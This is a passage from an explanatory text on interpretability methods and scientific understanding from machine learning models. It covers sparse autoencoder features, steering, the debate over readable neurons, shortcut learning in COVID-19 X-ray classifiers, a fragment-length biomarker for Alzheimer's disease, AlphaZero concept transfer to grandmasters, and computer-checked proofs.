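*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. The feature responded clearly to the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong places. The benchmark measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier that used Evo 2.

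The feature came that close without being trained to find prophages, which is impressive and suggests that Evo 2 learned something about them. But the feature behaves so differently from one genome to the next that the name "prophage feature" is too simple, and a biologist who only wanted to find prophages would do better with the classifier.

### Changing a feature

A match with a database shows that a feature is correlated with something in biology. To find out whether the network uses the feature, a scientist can change its strength inside the network and let the rest of the calculation continue:

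x(new) = x + (z(new) − zᵢ) · dᵢ

Setting z(new) to zero removes the feature, and setting it to a high value strengthens the feature. The formula changes the activations only along dᵢ, so it keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Simon and Zou found that changing a feature at some amino acids altered the model's predictions at others in ways that made sense. In the best-known example of changing a feature, Anthropic boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge no matter what users asked (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*).

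Boosting a feature shows that it *can* affect the output, but a very large boost may push the network into a state that no real input would produce. Removing the feature on ordinary inputs gives better evidence that the network normally relies on it. As when deleting inputs, the scientist should compare the effect with the effect of a random change of the same size, and check for other features that carry the same information.

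Some properties may not have a single direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network trained on a car in a valley, a standard exercise in machine learning. When researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one car position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and the car sometimes jumped to a different place. This can happen when a network stores a property along a curve. For example, if a network stored the time of day as a point on a clock face, the straight line from 12 to 6 would pass through the centre, which does not correspond to any time.

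### Random networks, unstable features and simpler methods

An autoencoder can find easily interpreted features even in a network that has learned nothing. Simon and Zou tested this by shuffling ESM-2's weights and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled network. None of its features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. Each amino acid's type is part of the input, and a random network can pass it along.

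In language models, common summary scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has found anything that the network learned. The text itself may contain many rare, separate features that random layers preserve. Some features in trained language models do clearly come from learned computation, and in ESM-2 the biological matches disappeared without the learned weights. A claim about a feature therefore needs a random network for comparison, just as a probe does.

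The features can also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Two runs on the same data can produce different features if their random starting weights differ. Researchers also choose the number of features, so one autoencoder might have a single feature for all barrel-shaped proteins, while a larger one divides them into families. For a project on errors in detecting large DNA changes, *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tried 31 autoencoder configurations on Evo 2, with between 2,048 and 32,768 features. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams who mapped the same language model got different results, and that some features were vaguer than their names, such as one for "God" that might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

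Two autoencoders that divide a network's representations into different features can both be useful to a scientist who only wants ideas to test. The disagreement is more of a problem if she wants to say which concepts the network contains. She should then train several autoencoders with different random starts and keep the features whose directions reappear.

Simpler methods often do better than sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. Astral Codex Ten says the same of attempts to use their features for tasks such as lie detection. The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, since a probe starts with labelled examples of what it should find. A scientist who has such labels should try a probe first, but an autoencoder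 is more useful when she doesn't know what to look for.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that most individual neurons, the units inside a network's layers, are readable and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped build the earlier view. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, his 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

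Cammarata's main example is a famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

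Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for a neuron starting with one pattern and adding related ones during training. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes two examples from the essay. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and encoded web addresses, which turned out to be "pr" words once translated or decoded. If this is typical, the meanings of a neuron that has several are usually related, whereas superposition would combine unrelated features because they rarely occur at the same time.

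The figures come from preliminary audits:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, a newer language model | About 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of weights, but he leaves the details to a companion paper.

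The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different standards, so they should not be read as a rise, as thezvi points out. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have several minor functions and still count as having one main function. With a sample of 500, the 70% figure has a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way, so the definition matters much more than the sample size.

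Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubts that a good description of what a neuron usually does can guarantee a complete picture of the neuron.

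Earlier results don't settle the dispute. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on early layers of the network with the cat-and-car neuron. The autoencoders split some mixed neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed by looking at single neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to group the inputs that activate a neuron, and may put words about causes and uses of prepositions in separate groups for the same neuron. But a neuron that responds to several related things could also produce several groups. To tell related groups from unrelated ones, researchers would have to measure whether the groups are more alike than expected by chance.

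People are also good at finding a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. A determined person could probably find a theme in a random list of the same length. The V-shape account has the advantage of predicting new cases. For example, Hindustan Times reports that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. An audit would be more convincing if people wrote each description first, used it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, and did the same for artificial neurons made by mixing unrelated ones.

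Simon and Zou found that few units in ESM-2 matched a known concept. This may not count against Cammarata's claim, because their model was tiny and he expects neurons to become narrower and easier to recognise as models grow. They also studied the numbers that each layer passes to the next, while he counts the neurons inside the layers. Repeating his audit on the neurons of a large protein model, and checking the results against Swiss-Prot, would test his claim without relying on anyone's sense of what counts as one meaning.

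## Checking the explanation against nature

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about nature. The additive model of pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. A test of faithfulness would not have caught the mistake, because the model's graph described the model correctly. Scientists who want to learn about nature also have to check the explanation against evidence from outside the model.

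### Sullivan's case for looking outside the model

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon through a learned model is a lack of this outside evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity.

People can ask how a model works, how a phenomenon could arise, or how it actually arises. Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, but not how it arose in a real city. Sullivan accepts that a model would give little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks scientists know more than this about deep networks. They know how they trained and tested a network, and attribution maps show roughly which features it relies on.

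She supports her argument by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already judge moles partly by their appearance |
| Deep Patient | 78 medical conditions, from health records | Mixed: doctors know that some records matter, but not why many of the diseases develop |
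| Face classifier | Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak: the proposed biological link is disputed |

Deep Patient's developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 people and tested its predictions on 76,214 of them. It was 15% more accurate than earlier methods and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that routine screening was the reason, since a doctor's order for a diabetes test is weak evidence of the disease if nearly everyone gets the test. Sullivan infers that the network relied partly on doctors' past decisions to order tests. Such a network could predict a disease well even if scientists could learn little from it about how the disease develops.

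The face classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that many of the features the classifier used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs.

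Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why the three networks, which are equally opaque, provide different amounts of understanding. To strengthen a weak link, scientists might run clinical trials, follow patients for years or check whether other statistical models find the same pattern.

### How much of the model must people understand?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that the link matters but think scientists also need to understand their networks better than they do now. Sullivan's comparison can't settle whether they are right, because the models in it differ in their links while scientists understand them all about equally well. The comparison may show that the link matters, but it doesn't show that understanding the network is unimportant.

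Räz and Beisbart also reject Sullivan's comparison between a network and a routine that calculates factorials. Someone who uses the routine without seeing its code still knows exactly which function it computes, but nobody knows which function a network that recognises handwritten digits computes. Even if every pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10²³⁶. People have labelled only a tiny fraction of these images and have no short rule for labelling the rest. Attribution maps help less than Sullivan suggests, because each map describes one prediction and some methods barely respond to what the network has learned.

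Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses. Explaining a phenomenon takes more, because a network may predict it successfully through an accidental correlation. They also doubt that Deep Patient provides even a possible explanation of schizophrenia. Its success shows that people can predict the disease from medical records but does not identify a possible cause.

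Sullivan is right that complete transparency would leave the most important question open. A scientist who understood every weight in the face classifier would still need evidence from biology to know whether hormones shape faces. She is also right that scientists can ignore most of a network's details, but they do need to know which features it uses. Suppose doctors had photographed suspicious moles beside a ruler and harmless ones without it. A network trained on those photographs might look for rulers, and the medical evidence about moles, however strong, would not support that network. Räz and Beisbart are therefore right that reducing link uncertainty usually involves learning something about the model.

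### Higher standards when errors cost more

Sullivan gives knowledge of the model a larger role in her later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She considers the harm that people can do by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. When the potential harm is greater, scientists need stronger outside evidence that the model's patterns hold in the world, and stronger evidence that their explanation is faithful to the model.

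A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose accepting a true claim brings a benefit B, accepting a false one does harm C, and the claim has a probability p of being true. Accepting it is worthwhile if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

p > C / (B + C)

If the harm equals the benefit, p has to be above 50%. If the harm is 19 times as large, p has to be above 95%.

Sullivan applies the higher standard to the face classifier because people have used theories linking faces to character to justify racism and eugenics. She thinks researchers studying such a model should use the most reliable explanation method available, even if it takes much more computation. A network that classifies handwritten numbers does not need the same scrutiny. Attribution maps showed that the face classifier relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which weakened the claim about hormones.

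The choice of data can involve the same risks. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested asking drivers their race, or having someone else judge it from their licence photographs. These methods could lead to different conclusions about bias, and wrongly concluding that there is no bias could prevent a necessary reform.

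In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) returns to the pneumonia project, whose researchers had assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumed link between hospital and home risk did not hold for people with asthma.

The harm an error could cause is a good reason to demand more evidence before accepting an explanation, but it does not change how strongly the existing evidence supports that explanation. Two scientists with equally good evidence may understand their subjects equally well, even if only one of them could do serious harm by being wrong.

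### How a model can exploit an irrelevant cue

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but has no dependable connection to what the scientist is studying. Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 scans, and each hospital prints its own mark in the corner. At Hospital A, 90% of the patients have the disease, and at Hospital B, 10% do. A model that looks only at the mark gives these results:

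| | Sick | Healthy | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 | "Sick" for every scan | 450 of 500 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 | "Healthy" for every scan | 450 of 500 |
| New hospital | 250 | 250 | The same for every scan | 250 of 500 |

The model is right 90% of the time at Hospitals A and B without using any information about the disease. At a new hospital, where the mark is unfamiliar and half the patients are sick, its accuracy falls to 50%. Testing it on more scans from Hospitals A and B would not reveal the problem, and neither would searching for duplicated scans, the simplest form of data leakage.

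Examining each hospital separately would help, but only with the right measure. Accuracy is still 90% at both, but the errors show that the model calls all 50 healthy people at Hospital A sick and misses all 50 sick people at Hospital B. Its AUC is 0.90 for the two hospitals together but 0.5 within either one.

This check is impossible if all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, because neither hospital has both kinds of patient to compare. The mark then predicts the disease perfectly. Researchers call this worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek of the University of Washington told the university's Allen School (2021) that it "allows an AI system to just learn to recognize datasets" instead of the disease.

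### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several had trained them on almost exactly this kind of data, with the positive scans from one source and the negative scans from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what they had learned. The team drew on four public collections, from which it removed unsuitable images:

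| | Scans with COVID-19 | Scans without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408, mostly from published papers and websites | 112,120 from one American hospital |
| Second dataset | 1,596 from several hospitals in one Spanish region | 96,270 from one hospital in the same region |

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new scans from both. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new scans from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did much worse on scans from the first, although the researchers had expected the second dataset to be safer because all its scans came from the same region.

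The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Some patients in the second dataset had tested positive without visible signs of disease in their lungs, which could have made the task harder, but the drop remained when the team counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Training also involves chance, so a single network could have given a misleading result, but Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team examined hundreds of models.

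To find the shortcuts, the team used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The attributions sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team also trained other networks to make scans without COVID-19 resemble scans with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed letters and changed the edges.

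DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected shortcuts by editing scans. When they swapped the side markers between one positive scan and one negative scan, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative scan and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more for the negative scan, and none lowered them more for the positive scan. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive scans, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show how strongly a network could respond to a shortcut but not how often shortcuts determined its prediction.

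Testing at new hospitals can also miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at unfamiliar hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut and do better than guessing in both places. Patients' positions in the image also differed between positive and negative scans in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The lost half of that performance supports most of this conclusion, but they did not measure how much of the other half came from shortcuts.

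*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that COVID-19 networks are likely to do very poorly on scans from new sources. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts. Covering up the letters and arrows would therefore not remove every shortcut.

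To discover these faults, the team had to find out which parts of the images the networks were using. Test scores alone would not have identified the faults, but nobody had to interpret millions of weights.

### Four steps for testing an explanation

Without a proof like the one about knots, a scientist can test an explanation in four steps:

1. **State the explanation as a prediction that could fail.** "Fragment length matters" is too vague. "Fragment length alone will distinguish patients from healthy people in another study" is better. Decide before looking at the new data which result would count against it.
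2. **Test it on independently collected data.** Use different people and, if possible, different equipment and staff. Compare sick and healthy people within each source, and check whether they differ in other ways, such as age and sex.
3. **Build a simple model from the named factor alone.** If it predicts well on the new data, the factor carries useful information without help from the black box. Success on the original data means much less, since a model that used only the hospital's mark would have been 90% accurate there.
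4. **Intervene where possible.** Editing an X-ray shows what the network uses. To learn about the disease, a scientist has to change something in cells, animals or patients. If that is impossible or unethical, she can follow people over time and see whether the factor changes before they become ill.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A study of Alzheimer's disease shows how far these steps can take an explanation. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control genes and differ between cell types. The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA with and without these tags. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes three versions of the network. Researchers at the company used the largest, which has 7 billion weights, to build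 a classifier that predicts from a blood sample whether someone has Alzheimer's.

In January 2026 Prima Mente and Goodfire published an analysis of the classifier. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment from the network's activations. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder and gradients to find which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

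The pattern has a plausible biological explanation. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and a common fragment length in blood is 167 base pairs, enough to go around one spool and include a short connecting piece. The mix of lengths depends partly on how cells die, so a disease that affects how cells die could change the mix.

The explanation led to a testable prediction that a simple model using only fragment lengths would recognise Alzheimer's in new people. The researchers had blood data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex. For each person, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 possible inputs. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data, kept the 11 inputs that proved useful in at least 90 of them, and fitted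 a logistic regression.

They also ranked the regions within each person, rather than comparing raw lengths between people, to guard against differences in how laboratories handle samples. If storage had shortened all of someone's fragments by the same amount, for example, the ranking would stay the same.

With so many possible inputs and so few people, good results on the original group would have proved little. Even if none of the 2,478 inputs had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass a standard 5% significance test by chance. Resampling gives only limited protection, because a coincidence among the original 81 people will tend to reappear in the resamples. The researchers therefore tested the model on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They compared it with models built in the same way from methylation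 and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from:

| Inputs | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The prediction passed, since the whole interval for fragment length is above 0.5, but 25 people is a very small sample. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so the claim that length works better is still tentative. The researchers tried six combinations of inputs on the same 25 people, which makes the highest score a little less impressive.

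The combined model did no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all diseases that damage the brain. That is possible, but a model that relied on a quirk of the original Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's data too. The result from OPTIMA is better evidence against such a quirk, unless both groups of Alzheimer's samples share it.

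The trade publication GEN reported much higher figures for Pleiades, with an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model, so they do not measure how well fragment length works alone.

The researchers say that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or something else that accompanies it in these samples. When they published, tests on larger groups were under way, but they had not yet done the laboratory experiments needed to establish a mechanism. If the AUC stayed at 0.78, a test on 250 people would narrow the interval to roughly 0.72 to 0.84. This could establish fragment length as a useful marker, even if it does not cause the disease. To find out why the lengths differ, biologists could disrupt the processes involved in Alzheimer's in living cells and measure the DNA that the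 cells release when they die.

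## Judging whether people have understood the result

After checking an explanation against the model and against nature, a scientist can still ask whether anyone understands the phenomenon better than before. What people can now do is better evidence of this than a feeling of understanding, which they can also have about a mistaken explanation.

### De Regt's criterion

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every physics experiment and chemical reaction. They argue that it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to grasp how the predictions arise.

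Philosophers have disagreed about what this extra thing is. Carl Hempel, who did foundational work on scientific explanation, dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of science. Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger emphasised being able to visualise it. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat models and pictures as tools that may help, and define understanding by an ability:

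- People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

For example, anyone who understands the earlier equation for cooling coffee knows that a hotter cup loses heat faster, so they can tell that adding cold milk straight away will leave the coffee warmer after ten minutes than adding the same milk at the end. With one part of milk at 5 °C to nine parts of coffee, and allowing for the larger volume to cool more slowly, the full calculation gives about 41 °C if the milk is added first and 38 °C if it is added last.

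*Technological Understanding* (2025) points out that, on de Regt's account, intelligibility depends on both the theory and the skills of the people using it, and that standards can vary between scientific communities. The equation for cloud cover may be intelligible to a climate scientist but not to a biologist who can calculate with it equally well.

The criterion, as Krenn and colleagues state it, does not require the theory to be true. A doctor could know the pneumonia model well enough to see at once that asthma will lower a patient's predicted risk. She would understand the model but could be badly wrong about asthma. If the goal is to understand nature, someone has to check her answers against nature.

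### Three ways a computer can help

Krenn and colleagues reviewed the literature and collected accounts from dozens of scientists who had gained new ideas with the help of computers. They distinguish three roles, which can overlap.

A computer can act as a "computational microscope" that reveals what experiments cannot yet show. For instance, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed previously unknown functions that differ between the protein's open and closed forms. This changed how biologists thought about the sugars attached to such proteins, and they could apply this new idea without simulating a whole system again.

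A computer's output can also inspire new ideas. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, where the researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and it became a general principle for thinking about matter under pressure. Similarly, a neural network led mathematicians to the natural slope of a knot.

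In both cases, people turned the computer's result into understanding. In the third role, the computer itself would understand, by generalising from observations and applying concepts to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this in science by 2022. According to *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), one of their conditions for such a system is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. The paper says it is unclear whether an AI system must understand something before people can learn it from the system, because people and AI systems may have different beliefs. Krenn and colleagues' own examples support this doubt, since people came to understand the spike protein and the ammonia with the help of programs that understood neither.

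### Tests for a new explanation

De Regt's criterion suggests three tests for people who have studied an explanation of a black box:

1. **Predict new cases.** Ask them which way the result will go in unfamiliar cases, and record their answers before anyone runs the model or does the experiment.
2. **Answer what-if questions.** *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts predicting how something would behave in counterfactual situations as a central part of understanding. Take the earlier function f = 2a + b + 3ab. Someone who remembers only that b had a positive attribution score will say that raising b always raises the output. Someone who understands the interaction will know that it lowers the output when a is −1.
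3. **Use the idea without the model.** Krenn and colleagues imagine a computer discovering the best material yet for storing energy. This could transform batteries, but chemists would not have understood it unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without more computation.

The questions should include cases where people's old beliefs would give the wrong answer. A comparison group should see the same data and predictions without the explanation, since people may improve just from practice. There should also be enough questions to make a high score from guessing unlikely. If there are ten questions and each answer is either "up" or "down", someone who guesses will get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

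### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses these evaluations to explore possible continuations.

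The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations, much like the concept directions described earlier, but without labelled examples. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered, and found the v that minimised

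|v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list for a rejected one. Suppose there are two units and two steps, and the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) for the chosen continuation, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) for the rejected one. The first unit is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps, so v can point along that unit alone. It can't point along the second unit alone, because that unit is lower in the chosen continuation at the second step (2 versus 3). A v of all zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working program needs a minimum margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

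Most of the directions they found were of little use, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

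The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passed fits AlphaZero's games better than the sampled human games, but human players might still know it and rarely use it.

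Four grandmasters took part. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the article, thank them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous:

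| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the good square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the continuation. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

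The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error for eight gains, three ties and two losses must be at least about 0.32. Even at that minimum, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The players probably improved, but it is very uncertain by how much.

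The cause is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, but there were so few that the later ones could have been easier by chance. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who, like the early version of the program, studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without one, it is unclear whether the players learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

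Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. One player found the right move in the first round but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan, then failed on a new puzzle for the same concept. But players in the last round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another, so the scores may not reflect everything they had learned. The study tested players on new cases, which they solved without the program, but did not systematically include what-if questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would let them explore such questions.

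### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

Checking a result and understanding it are easier to tell apart in mathematics. In his 2018 essay *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz complained that AlphaZero seemed to have discovered principles of chess but could not share them. He noted that mathematicians had faced a similar problem for years, and gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

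Part of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, merge it into one of them. The smaller map needs only four colours. When we restore the country, its neighbours use at most three of those colours, so one is free. The original map therefore did not need five colours, which is a contradiction.

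Every flat map has a country with at most five neighbours, but a country with exactly five is much harder to handle than one with fewer. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 that mathematicians accepted for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the five-neighbour case. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with a list of well over 1,000 arrangements of countries. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these arrangements, and used a computer to show that no smallest counterexample can contain any of them.

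Some mathematicians doubted the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because nobody could check it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it brought a kind of experiment into mathematics, since people had to trust the computer's result. In 2005 Georges Gonthier largely settled whether the proof was correct by checking a later version of the whole proof with Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People can therefore have excellent reasons to believe a proof too long for anyone to follow in full, and a proof they can read may still be wrong, as Kempe's was. Whether the computer proof explains *why* four colours are enough is still open to dispute.

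The same issue arises with Lean, another proof assistant, when AI systems write the proofs. By 2026 such systems were producing new proofs, and Lean had checked some of them. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from Lean's axioms. Proofs that Lean has not checked still need human referees.

Even a checked proof may establish something other than what people intended, because someone has to translate the theorem into Lean's language. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who overlooked this could write a formal statement that means something different from the textbook theorem, and Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. People therefore have to read the statement carefully, even if they never read the proof.

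Mathematicians can test their understanding of the four-colour proof with what-if questions, such as why the argument fails on the surface of a doughnut, where some maps need seven colours. Someone who understands the argument can explain that it starts from a country with five or fewer neighbours, and a map on a doughnut may not have one. A mathematician who knows only that a computer has accepted the proof cannot answer that question.

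### Physics that no physicist can follow

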